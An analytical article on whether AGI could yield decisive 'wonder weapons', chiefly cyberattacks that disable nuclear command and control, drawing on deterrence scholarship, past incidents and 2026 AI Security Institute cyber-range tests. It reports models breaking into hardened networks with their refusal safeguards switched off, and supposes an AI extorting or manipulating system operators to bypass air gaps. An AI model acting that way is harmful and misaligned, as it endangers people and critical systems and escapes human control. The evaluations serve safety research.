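# AGI wonder weapons: disarming cyberattacks, transparent battlefields and superhuman command in war

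## What an AGI wonder weapon is supposed to do

An AGI wonder weapon is a hypothetical military capability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make possible and that would give its first owner a decisive advantage over every rival. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a February 2025 paper by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy research organisation, lists "the sudden emergence of decisive wonder weapons" first among the problems AGI might create. Mitre repeated the claim to a US Senate subcommittee that March. His example was software so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that it would deliver a "splendid first cyber strike", after which the enemy could not hit back.

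In that example, the enemy loses only the ability to retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. It would still have any nuclear missiles it had before. Most of the later argument is about the harder case, in which the enemy can't retaliate with nuclear weapons either.

Mitre distinguished a wonder weapon from a slower shift in the balance of power as rival armed forces adopt AGI at scale. He told the senators that, in the slower contest, military history suggests adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it first. A wonder weapon would arrive suddenly, and being first would matter most. In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre also urged the US government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" itself.

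"Wonder weapon" translates the German *Wunderwaffe*. In the Second World War, Nazi Germany's propaganda ministry used the word for revolutionary weapons that would supposedly turn the war around, and used it more as the war went worse. Most of these weapons either never got past the prototype or reached the front too late and in numbers too small to matter. German speakers now mostly use the word ironically.

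AGI means AI that does a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled humans, though definitions vary. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) uses this definition in its discussion of war. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

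The difference between AGI and superintelligence affects how plausible a wonder weapon is. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) base their analysis on superintelligence because they think it is the clearest case for a decisive advantage. They point out that a state might gain from AGI only by spreading it through its economy, and that if the technology spread as gradually as those of the Industrial Revolution, other states could probably keep up. The political scientist James Fearon ignores the distinction in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, because strategists have made revolutionary claims about everything from today's models to superintelligence and he wants his objections to apply to all of them.

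### Why nuclear retaliation sets the standard

Deterring a state means convincing it that an action would do it more harm than good. Between nuclear powers, this rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. As long as two rivals both have it, attacking first would be suicidal, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, put it in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit with a podcast on global risks. A disarming strike removes an enemy's ability to retaliate. The older literature calls this a "splendid first strike", a term Mitre adapts for his cyber example.

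States protect their second strike in different ways. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles in hardened silos, bombers, and ballistic missile submarines, which survive by staying undetected. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also use mobile launchers, large missile-firing vehicles that survive by moving and hiding. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in the same 80,000 Hours interview that the United States never adopted mobile launchers because Americans would not have put up with nuclear missiles on their roads.

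Nuclear weapons changed international politics partly because they are so destructive. Fearon, following the strategist Thomas Schelling, thinks it matters more that a state can use them against an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on its soldiers, its economy and its allies. North Korea has a minuscule economy and a fairly small population. South Korea has more than twice as many people, the United States about 14 times as many and China about 50 times as many. Before nuclear weapons, North Korea would have needed a powerful protector. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, even though the United States has thousands more warheads.

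Nuclear powers still come into conflict, but in a different form. Fearon compares the old form to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and the new one to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker side can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. Winter-Levy gave the example of the United States and Russia. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but Washington has little leverage on matters that Russia cares about enough.

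Goldstein and Salib argue that nuclear deterrence protects a state's vital interests but leaves much of the rest of the world open to conventional force. Their example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. American nuclear weapons did not stop it because it did not threaten the existence of the United States and because no one would have believed a threat to start a nuclear war over it.

### Two levels of advantage

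Claims about wonder weapons fall into a modest kind and an extreme kind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the modest kind "subnuclear dominance", meaning that a state could project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed in place. Its examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and new generations of drones.

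Dominance of this sort would still change a great deal. Goldstein and Salib argue that a United States that lost the AGI race could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the globe, because it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over, say, Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon, who doubts most of the larger claims, accepts much of this. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks AGI-guided targeting might likewise help a state seize disputed ground, for instance in the opening phase of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He adds that such advantages are not particularly new in the history of military technology.

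Hendrycks and colleagues call the extreme kind a "strategic monopoly". It would end the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the owner's will. They compare the owner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The weapons that might bring it about include sensors that reveal submarines throughout the ocean, AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher, and a missile shield that stops whatever an adversary fires back. They also list the "fog-of-war machine", RAND researcher Edward Geist's name for AI used to confuse an enemy's sensors and analysts on a large scale, and allow for inventions that nobody can foresee.

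Their division between subnuclear and extreme weapons is less firm than it looks, because it depends less on the tool than on whether the tool can reach the retaliatory force. They class the cyberweapon as subnuclear because they picture it destroying infrastructure, but the same skill would belong with the extreme kind if it were turned on the communications through which a government orders a nuclear launch.

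Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage only if it undermined nuclear retaliation and improved military capability quickly. If capability improved only gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep pace, or see what was coming and interfere, by threats or by force, before the leader finished.

### Three ways around a second strike

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani described three ways a state could undermine an adversary's second strike. It could destroy the whole arsenal, disable the system that commands it, or intercept what the adversary launches.

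A classic disarming strike destroys the adversary's arsenal. The attacker has to locate all of the adversary's weapons, including those on submarines at sea and launchers on the move, and hit them before they can be launched.

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state orders its nuclear weapons to fire or holds them back. Disabling this system leaves the weapons intact but keeps launch orders from reaching the crews, so the missiles are not fired. Because communications can be restored, Fearon regards this as a temporary gain that the attacker would have to follow with physical attacks on the weapons or the overthrow of the government.

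Missile defence intercepts missiles after launch, so it doesn't require knowing where they were hidden. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that better sensors and targeting could greatly improve missile defence. He adds that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. As an early example, he cites Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 projectiles, of which Israel and its allies reportedly stopped 99 percent.

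The example is weaker than it sounds because Iran used conventional explosives, so the defenders could tolerate 1 percent getting through. If three of 300 nuclear warheads got through, they could destroy three cities. Fearon thinks the physics and engineering of a near-perfect shield are even harder than those of a disarming strike. The other side can make its missiles change course unpredictably, surround them with decoys, or use other weapons instead. Before anyone had AGI, Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered autonomous torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences.

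An attacker could also combine the methods, destroying most of an arsenal and intercepting the rest. Neither method would then have to work as well as it would alone, but the attacker would have to get more things right at once.

### Who expects such weapons, and who doubts them

Many people believe that the first state with sufficiently advanced AI could neutralise everyone else's defences with little effort or loss. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "dominance doctrine" and contrasts it with two other views, that humanity would lose control of superintelligence and that AI will transform work without overturning the military order.

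Aschenbrenner gives the plainest version of the dominance view, arguing that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would probably be enough to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent before the rival could use it. Hendrycks and colleagues are more guarded. They write that weapons "might" or "could" end mutual deterrence, and they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close to doing so. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large enough lead in AI could undo the restraint that nuclear weapons have imposed since the late 1950s.

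Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to give an attacker high confidence in a disarming strike against a state that has arranged its forces well. Geist's 2023 book, which Fearon draws on, argues that finding a whole hidden arsenal by combining data from many sensors may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that they expect deterrence to survive in most cases, because the technical problems are severe and the other side will respond. Goldstein and Salib accept that Aschenbrenner could be right, but they write that the targeted weapons are simple, well hidden and not connected to networks, and that it is "far from obvious" that AGI could neutralise them.

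These people disagree more about where to start the analysis than about how clever the machines will be. Aschenbrenner starts with invention, and argues that a billion automated scientists doing decades of military research in years will find something. Fearon starts with the attack, which no one can rehearse at full scale and which has thousands of steps that must all succeed on the first try. He also complains that assuming a machine limited only by the laws of physics leaves nothing to discuss about policy. The pace of AI progress matters to both sides. Lalwani conceded that a very fast take-off could change her assessment, since her side's argument relies on the weaker state having time to respond.

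A mistaken belief in wonder weapons could do harm by itself. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe an all-out race among states that expect the winner to gain an overwhelming advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that, in a crisis, a government that feared a disarming strike might be quick to attack, even if its fear were groundless.

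### Three scenarios and two uses of AGI

The published claims fall into three main scenarios. In the cyberattack scenario, AGI breaks into the computers that an enemy's forces depend on and leaves the enemy unable to retaliate. In the transparent battlefield scenario, sensors and analysis make it possible to find and track anything of military value on land or at sea at all times, so that conventional or nuclear weapons can destroy it. In the superhuman command scenario, a machine plans and directs a war better than any human general. Goldstein and Salib illustrate the appeal of superhuman command by imagining the Allies of the Second World War with tens of millions of scientists of Robert Oppenheimer's calibre, devising strategies as well as weapons.

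A disarming cyberattack would prevent a second strike by disabling the enemy's arsenal, and a transparent battlefield would do so by revealing where the arsenal is so that it can be destroyed. Superhuman command is supposed to let an army use the means it already has far better than its opponent uses its own. It adds no other way to prevent a second strike, because however good the plan is, something still has to find, disable or intercept the missiles.

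All three scenarios mix two different uses of AGI. A state can use the system directly as a hacker, intelligence analyst or planner, or it can have the system invent new hardware, such as better sensors, drones and interceptors, and then build it. Aschenbrenner relies on both. Factories would have to make millions of his mouse-sized drones, which would slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces. But he also suggests that the first superintelligences might be enough by themselves, even before they were widely deployed, because superhuman hacking could shut down an opponent's military.

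The two uses would take effect at different speeds. Fearon points out that an idea for a weapon becomes a capability only after someone has built the factories and settled many small design questions, and an army has learned to use the result. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that military strength may depend mainly on having large quantities of weapons such as drones, and that AGI may not speed up manufacturing enough, at least at first, because robotics has advanced slowly compared with AI software. The longer building takes, the more time a rival has to notice, copy, hide or threaten.

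Direct use avoids most of that delay, so it fits Mitre's "sudden emergence" far better. Transparency is an intermediate case. AGI could immediately analyze the data that satellites and other sensors already collect, but if those sensors cannot detect a quiet submarine, someone has to design, build and deploy new ones. A cyberattack comes closest to pure direct use because it requires no factory, though it does need computing power, skill and a way into the target.

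## How a disarming cyberattack would have to work

A disarming cyberattack can target an enemy's hackers or its nuclear forces. The two are easy to confuse because both start with breaking into computers, but a failed attack on nuclear forces is far more dangerous, because the attacker may lose its cities rather than just get hacked.

The attack on hackers is the "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described. He also asked senators to imagine an AI company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of human programmers. A state that had such a workforce to itself could attack the computers its rival's hackers use. Much of the work would be defensive, because the state would also have to search its own power grid, banks and military networks for anything those hackers had planted earlier. Planted software can do damage even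 after the hackers have lost their computers.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that an AGI able to find and remove all of an adversary's cyber exploits while disabling its command systems could greatly help a conventional attack, at least in the short run. He does not know whether this is realistic, or whether the adversary would find out about it beforehand.

To prevent nuclear retaliation, the attacker has to disable nuclear command and control. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that the US command and control system runs on more than 150 systems, while an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point gives a figure of more than 250, automated to varying degrees. They include satellites that detect the heat of missile launches, radars, sensors that detect nuclear explosions, fixed and mobile command centres, and the links between all of these and the nuclear forces.

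An attacker could leave some of these systems working but would have to block every route by which an order could reach any crew that still had a usable weapon. A government that lost its radars would be partly blind but could still order retaliation. Some of the routes start in bunkers 700 metres underground. That depth protects them from a direct nuclear hit but not from hacking, which Winter-Levy considers both the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command and the most uncertain.

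### Getting in

The usual defense against hacking is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer system from outside networks. Fearon imagines an AGI that could quickly break into another country's nuclear command system and disable it or take it over. The country responds by rigorously air-gapping the system. The AGI then gets around the gap by finding the system's operators and brainwashing or extorting them, or by doing the same to the country's leaders. Fearon admits that he is not sure what anyone could do about that, and adds that in such a world nuclear weapons might not even be among the five biggest problems.

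That is a fair reply to mass mind control, but it doesn't address ordinary recruitment. Intelligence services have always recruited insiders with money, blackmail and lies, and an AI that wrote persuasively and knew a lot about its targets could presumably do it more often. One corrupted technician might be enough to compromise one isolated system. But preventing retaliation altogether would take insiders in many places, and each new approach raises the chance that somebody reports it.

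No country can air-gap everything. Fearon thinks nuclear weapon systems are already significantly isolated and could be isolated much more carefully, but orders still have to reach crews, and some must travel by radio. He expects that strong encryption, combined with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold, could make those channels impenetrable. These codes stop an attacker from reading or forging an order, but they don't ensure that the crew receives it.

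Air gaps have also failed. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in June 2010, infected control computers at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant that were not connected to the internet. It ran the plant's centrifuges, which spin fast to enrich uranium, at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. By the usual estimate, Iran lost about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. It replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it.

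Even a perfectly isolated system depends on outside suppliers for its chips, software, spare parts and test equipment. These often pass through a long series of companies, and no government can inspect every component. A flaw planted at a factory would enter the system when the armed forces installed the part. The attacker would have to wait for that, and armed forces replace nuclear equipment slowly.

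Greater intelligence would help an attacker deceive people and find flaws, a task AI systems already do well in tests. It would not create a connection where none exists or make a customer buy new equipment sooner.

### Learning the system and staying hidden

Once inside, the attacker has to understand what it has reached, which has been a weak point of cyberattacks in general. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a RAND paper by Sulmeyer (2026), gives three reasons why cyber operations have mostly had narrow effects rather than the broad, lasting ones theorists expected. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work within complicated secrecy rules, and to assemble enough experts. Sulmeyer argues that AI will significantly expand what cyberattacks can achieve, mainly by ending the shortage of experts.

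More experts would help against nuclear command systems, where much of the equipment is secret and unlike anything in civilian use. A million automated engineers could read unfamiliar code far faster than any human team, but they could only study what someone had obtained. They couldn't work out by reasoning alone whether a base keeps old telephones, or what a crew has orders to do when its usual radio channel goes silent.

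The attacker can't fill these gaps by experiment. As Winter-Levy pointed out, testing malware on the real network might look like the start of a first strike, so the attacker would have to practise on a virtual or physical model. That model would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a highly classified system. The makers of Stuxnet had an easier task because, according to press reports, they could rehearse on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's.

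The attacker also has to keep its access until it attacks. Winter-Levy thinks an operation against nuclear command would probably require a lasting presence in the adversary's networks, which the adversary might discover at any time. The defenders can also end that presence by accident when they replace a computer or change how they work. An attacker that wants to be ready in a crisis may therefore have to break in repeatedly over years.

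Discovery of an intrusion could be dangerous for both sides, because the victim can't easily tell spying from preparation for war. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Ryabikhin (2019) writes that military experts have discussed using nuclear weapons to deter a massive cyberattack on national command and early-warning systems, since such an attack could be the prelude to a nuclear strike. Ryabikhin, a former Soviet Air Force officer, sees many reasons not to respond with nuclear weapons, including the difficulty of proving who was responsible.

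A capable AI might hide better than human hackers do, by adapting its behaviour to each network and watching for signs that the defenders had noticed something. But the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that automated attacks will be faster but more likely to go wrong or get caught. That is plausible for a hurried campaign against many targets, though less convincing for a system that surpasses the best human operators in judgment as well as speed. Even such a system could not be sure what the defenders had seen and kept secret.

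### Hitting everything at once, for long enough

If only part of a command system fails, the government can send its orders through the rest. So the attacker has to disable as much of it as possible at the same moment, with as little warning as possible. Software is well suited to this because it can act in thousands of places at once.

Russia's attack on the satellite internet provider Viasat is the clearest wartime example. It began on 24 February 2022, about an hour before the invasion of Ukraine, according to MIT Technology Review's *Russia hacked an American satellite company one hour before the Ukraine invasion* (2022). Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off its network within about 45 minutes, including most of those active in Ukraine. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, puts the total at 40,000 to 45,000.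 Britain, the United States and the European Union formally blamed Russia on 10 May 2022, according to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*. Russia denies carrying out any offensive cyber operations.

The attack had a much smaller military effect than one might expect from the number of modems. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, explained in an interview for Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications* that the military had lost a backup service while its main communications kept working. He had earlier told reporters that the attack caused a "really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war", and many people had taken this to mean that it had crippled the army. The European research consortium EuRepoC (2023) also concluded that the effect on the military and police was limited. The attack also disrupted 5,800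 wind turbines in Germany.

Viasat largely stabilised the network within hours and fully within several days. By the end of March, the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The attack had not physically damaged the old ones, but replacing them was often the quickest way to reconnect customers.

The attackers could disable so many modems at once because the modems were alike and belonged to a single part of the network, which another company ran on Viasat's behalf. A nuclear command system is harder to attack this way. Winter-Levy said that states build in separate systems that use different frequencies and software, or no digital technology at all. An attacker would need a different method for each system, and all the methods would have to work on the same day. AGI could prepare many methods in parallel and time them precisely, but it couldn't hack a channel that contains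 no computer.

A 2010 accident showed that a single fault can affect many missiles at once. On 23 October, a control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 Minuteman III intercontinental missiles for nearly 45 minutes, according to *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010). *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that these were one-ninth of the country's land-based missiles and that officials had no indication of hacking.

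The squadron's five launch control centres regularly sent electronic queries to each missile to check its condition. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the evidence pointed to a failed part, which put these queries out of step until they blocked one another. The crews took about 45 minutes to diagnose and isolate the problem. The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles.

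How much a 45-minute outage would help an attacker depends on the target. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. If an attacker could prevent silo-based missiles from launching for 45 minutes, its own warheads could reach the silos before the defenders recovered. The same outage would do little against a submarine on a months-long patrol, because the crew could receive the launch order later.

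This is why Fearon considers disabling a command system only a temporary gain. He also considers an attack that disables the weapons themselves, with Stuxnet as his example. He expects this to be temporary too, although rebuilding could in principle take a long time. Winter-Levy similarly said that a cyberattack might give the attacker time to track down the enemy's submarines and mobile launchers. Its effects would then have to last as long as the search, and they would be of little use if the search failed.

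AGI might attack repeatedly, watching the repairs and breaking each system again as it came back, so that short outages became a long one. This could work against defenders who kept restoring the same computers. It would be less effective if they disconnected those computers and sent orders another way, and the attacker would have to keep its access after the defenders knew they had an intruder.

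### Knowing that it worked

Before relying on a cyberattack, the attacker would have to know that it had succeeded. Silence on an enemy network could mean that the network has failed, but the enemy might also have switched to a backup the attacker doesn't know about, or be staying silent on purpose. AGI could give a better estimate by comparing signals from many sources. But the attacker most needs to know whether a distant crew would launch, with or without an order, and there may be no signal of that until the crew acts.

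Fearon notes that the doubt affects both sides. Commanders who suspect that someone has penetrated their systems can't tell whether a malfunction is an enemy attack or an ordinary fault. He thinks that if both sides had this worry, it could make peace slightly more likely, because each would be less confident in any complex operation it started.

The effects of a cyberattack can be hard to establish even after it is over. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, during a blackout in Caracas. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* reports that US officials told the *New York Times* that cyberattacks had cut the power and disrupted air defence radars. According to the officials cited in SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*, the hackers restored power in Caracas within minutes,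 while some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying had none for up to three days.

Hacking may not explain the whole blackout. Brumfield's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes photographs and videos of significant physical damage to at least three electrical substations. Bombing or sabotage there could account for the longer outages. President Trump credited the blackout to "a certain expertise that we have", a public claim that Lawfare, an American national security publication, calls unprecedented. But a government that wants rivals to fear its cyber capabilities has reasons to exaggerate their role.

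The United States also opened its war against Iran on 28 February 2026 with cyber operations. General Dan Caine, the country's highest-ranking officer, called Cyber Command and Space Command the "first movers". Defense One's *Cyber, Space Commands were among 'first movers' in strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes him as saying that they left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively". American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Space Command Among ‘First Movers’ in Strikes Against Iran*. Caine did not explain what Cyber Command had done, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted, so outsiders can't separate its effects from those of the space forces or the bombs.

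*Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty*, from the Royal United Services Institute in London, asked whether the war would show that cyberattacks are mainly useful for opening an attack or can also sustain its effects. Iran did respond. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported unprecedented barrages of ballistic missiles, and Iran was still firing on 5 April, five weeks into the war, according to the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026).

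### Forces that can fire without orders

Iran could keep firing partly because it had prepared for its commanders to lose contact with the capital. Around 2009 it reorganised the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which runs its missile forces, so that each of the country's 31 provinces had its own headquarters and chain of command. On 1 March 2026 the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were isolated and acting on "general instructions given to them in advance", as The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organisation, reported.

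Independent units still needed some communication. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute told the *Financial Times* that local commanders still needed some kind of command system, and that missile crews might be using field telephones or even messengers. The units' independence also led to mistakes. Araghchi blamed autonomous units that Tehran could not reach directly for strikes on Oman.

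Iran's experience is relevant to nuclear retaliation, even though Iran has no nuclear weapons and its missiles carried conventional explosives. It shows that an attacker can cause severe disruption and still fail to prevent a response, which could be catastrophic against a nuclear power.

Nuclear states have several ways to retaliate when their leaders are dead or out of contact. British submarines, for example, carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. Lalwani explained that if the commander concludes that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, the commander opens the letter, which may contain an instruction to retaliate. A hacker can't change a letter that is already on board. But the arrangement depends on the commander's judgment, and a loss of communications alone would not prove that Britain had been destroyed.

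A leader can also delegate the authority to launch. North Korea's revised constitution, whose text South Korea released in May 2026, gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and says that he "may also delegate" authority to use them to the state's nuclear command organisation. *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) suggests that North Korea wants to be able to retaliate after a strike that kills its leadership. It adds that without delegation, missile units hiding in remote areas might lose contact and be unable to join the response.

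This policy may not be new. Analysts at 38 North, a website that covers North Korean affairs, judge it highly probable in *Quick Take* (2026) that the article makes public a plan that has existed for years, and they point to a 2022 law on nuclear forces. The Modern War Institute essay quotes a North Korean statement from that year that if an attack endangers the nuclear command system, a strike will follow "automatically and immediately". The essay takes this as a hint that North Korea may want full automation. The 2026 text fits better with handing authority to other people, since it gives Kim an option and mentions no machine. But if North Korea means what it said in 2022, a cyberattack on its command system could set off the launch that the attack was supposed to prevent.

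Russia's Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, is the most elaborate arrangement of this kind. A launch normally requires codes from at least two of Russia's three "nuclear briefcases", the portable terminals held by the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Ryabikhin describes Perimeter as a duplicate system meant to guarantee a launch if an attack destroys the normal one. It entered service in 1986, and the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still in service.

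Perimeter is supposed to launch command missiles, which carry transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly, they broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles in silos and on submarines. An attacker that had cut the cables and disabled the ground stations would then face a communications network that had not existed minutes earlier.

It is less certain who or what makes the decision. Winter-Levy described Perimeter as a system designed to trigger retaliation automatically. But according to David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, as quoted by the military news site Warrior Maven, duty officers in a deep bunker can launch the command missiles only after the leadership has given permission in advance, sensors have detected the shock of nuclear explosions, and all communications have failed. Ryabikhin warns that most of what people know about the system comes from rumour, including a claim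 that it relies on artificial intelligence.

If Hoffman is right, an attacker that cut all of Russia's communications would fulfil one of the conditions for retaliation. A cyberattack alone would not produce the shock of a nuclear explosion, but a nuclear strike to finish off the weapons would. Perimeter's sensors and links might also have flaws, and AGI might find some of them, but the attacker would be relying on its knowledge of a system whose basic design is still disputed.

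All these arrangements make a disarming cyberattack harder, but they also loosen leaders' control over the weapons. The Institute for the Study of War notes that Kim has to balance his wish for absolute control against the ability to retaliate. A government that feared AI hackers might give more people launch authority, which would raise the risk of a launch its leaders did not want.

### Who finds the flaws first

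An AI needs largely the same skills to repair a system as to break into one. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, argued this in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. He said that whoever gets the technology first has a "significant but perishable" advantage. The leader can fix its own software before others attack it, or plant something in an opponent's software before the opponent fixes it. Danzig sees AI as a new form of armament that will keep evolving, and he does not expect either side to win for good.

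Irregular Warfare Initiative goes further and expects defenders to have the long-term advantage, because AI is good at spotting vulnerabilities and intrusions. It also thinks automation probably won't make a "cyber Pearl Harbor" more likely. Sulmeyer's argument points the other way, because ending the shortage of experts would remove the main limit on large attacks. Winter-Levy calls the balance between attackers and defenders a big open question, but he expects nuclear command networks to be among a state's best-protected systems.

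A defender with the same AI has one clear advantage because it can inspect its own systems openly. It has the designs and can question the engineers and run tests that would expose an intruder. But once it finds a flaw, someone still has to write the fix, make sure it does not block a legitimate launch order, and install it on equipment that may be at sea. An attacker can use any flaw that has not been fixed.

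Defense is harder for a state that lacks AGI when its rival has it. The state can't count on finding flaws as quickly as the attacker, and the perishable advantage Danzig describes may last long enough to matter. But it can depend less on software. Fearon recommends redundant communications and secure control systems even against current technology. Printed codes, sealed letters and orders given in advance require no advanced AI. A state can adopt these measures before it knows whether its rival has found a way into its systems.

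## What AI hackers can do in 2026

The best evidence of what AI hackers can do comes from cyber ranges, simulated computer networks used to measure skill at attack and defence. On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports that two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest range without human help in every run they completed.

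### The Zero Energy test

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The builders of earlier AISI ranges had planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI wanted to test whether a model could discover and exploit a route by itself, according to its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

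The network had three separately administered parts, for corporate, management and research computers. Its protections included signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that monitored each machine for malicious activity. The models' only goal was to gain administrator control over the research computers, and AISI gave them no advice on how to do it.

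GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI cautions that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompts (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

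Both Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the systems, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. Such research matters for a disarming cyberattack because an attacker that can only reuse known techniques would struggle with equipment that no outsider has attacked before.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. No security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to the intrusion, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden. The builders had switched off one of Windows' protections because it clashed with the simulation, and the computers' updates dated from before September 2026. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without breaking into the outward-facing machines.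 The models still had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI regards them as having started with a foothold inside the network. Getting that foothold would be a large part of the work in an attack on nuclear command.

AISI also disabled the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. That matters a lot for judging the risk from the public versions, but much less here, because a government that controlled the most capable model would presumably run it without safeguards too.

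In other respects the test may understate what the models can do. They had no internet access and no human to guide them, and AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". At $168 a run, a thousand such attacks would cost a state less than the yearly salary of one good security engineer in the United States. Sulmeyer's argument that AI will end the shortage of expert hackers looks well supported, at least for networks like this one.

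### From April to December

Only months earlier, in April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that a model from Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the next best model completed 16 steps on average. Two years before that, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks.

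By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview was finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10. The April version had got stuck on Cooling Tower's office computers and never reached the industrial equipment.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even that trend. By then the measure was close to its limit, because the longest task took a human 12 hours, only six took 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

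Zero Energy was meant to be a harder test that would last. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

This pace counts against the argument that nuclear deterrence will survive because the weaker state will have time to respond. AI hackers went from their first success on a weakly defended network to reliable success on a well-defended one in less than eight months. Few armed forces could redesign and replace a command network in that time, although they could disconnect parts of it or issue new standing orders.

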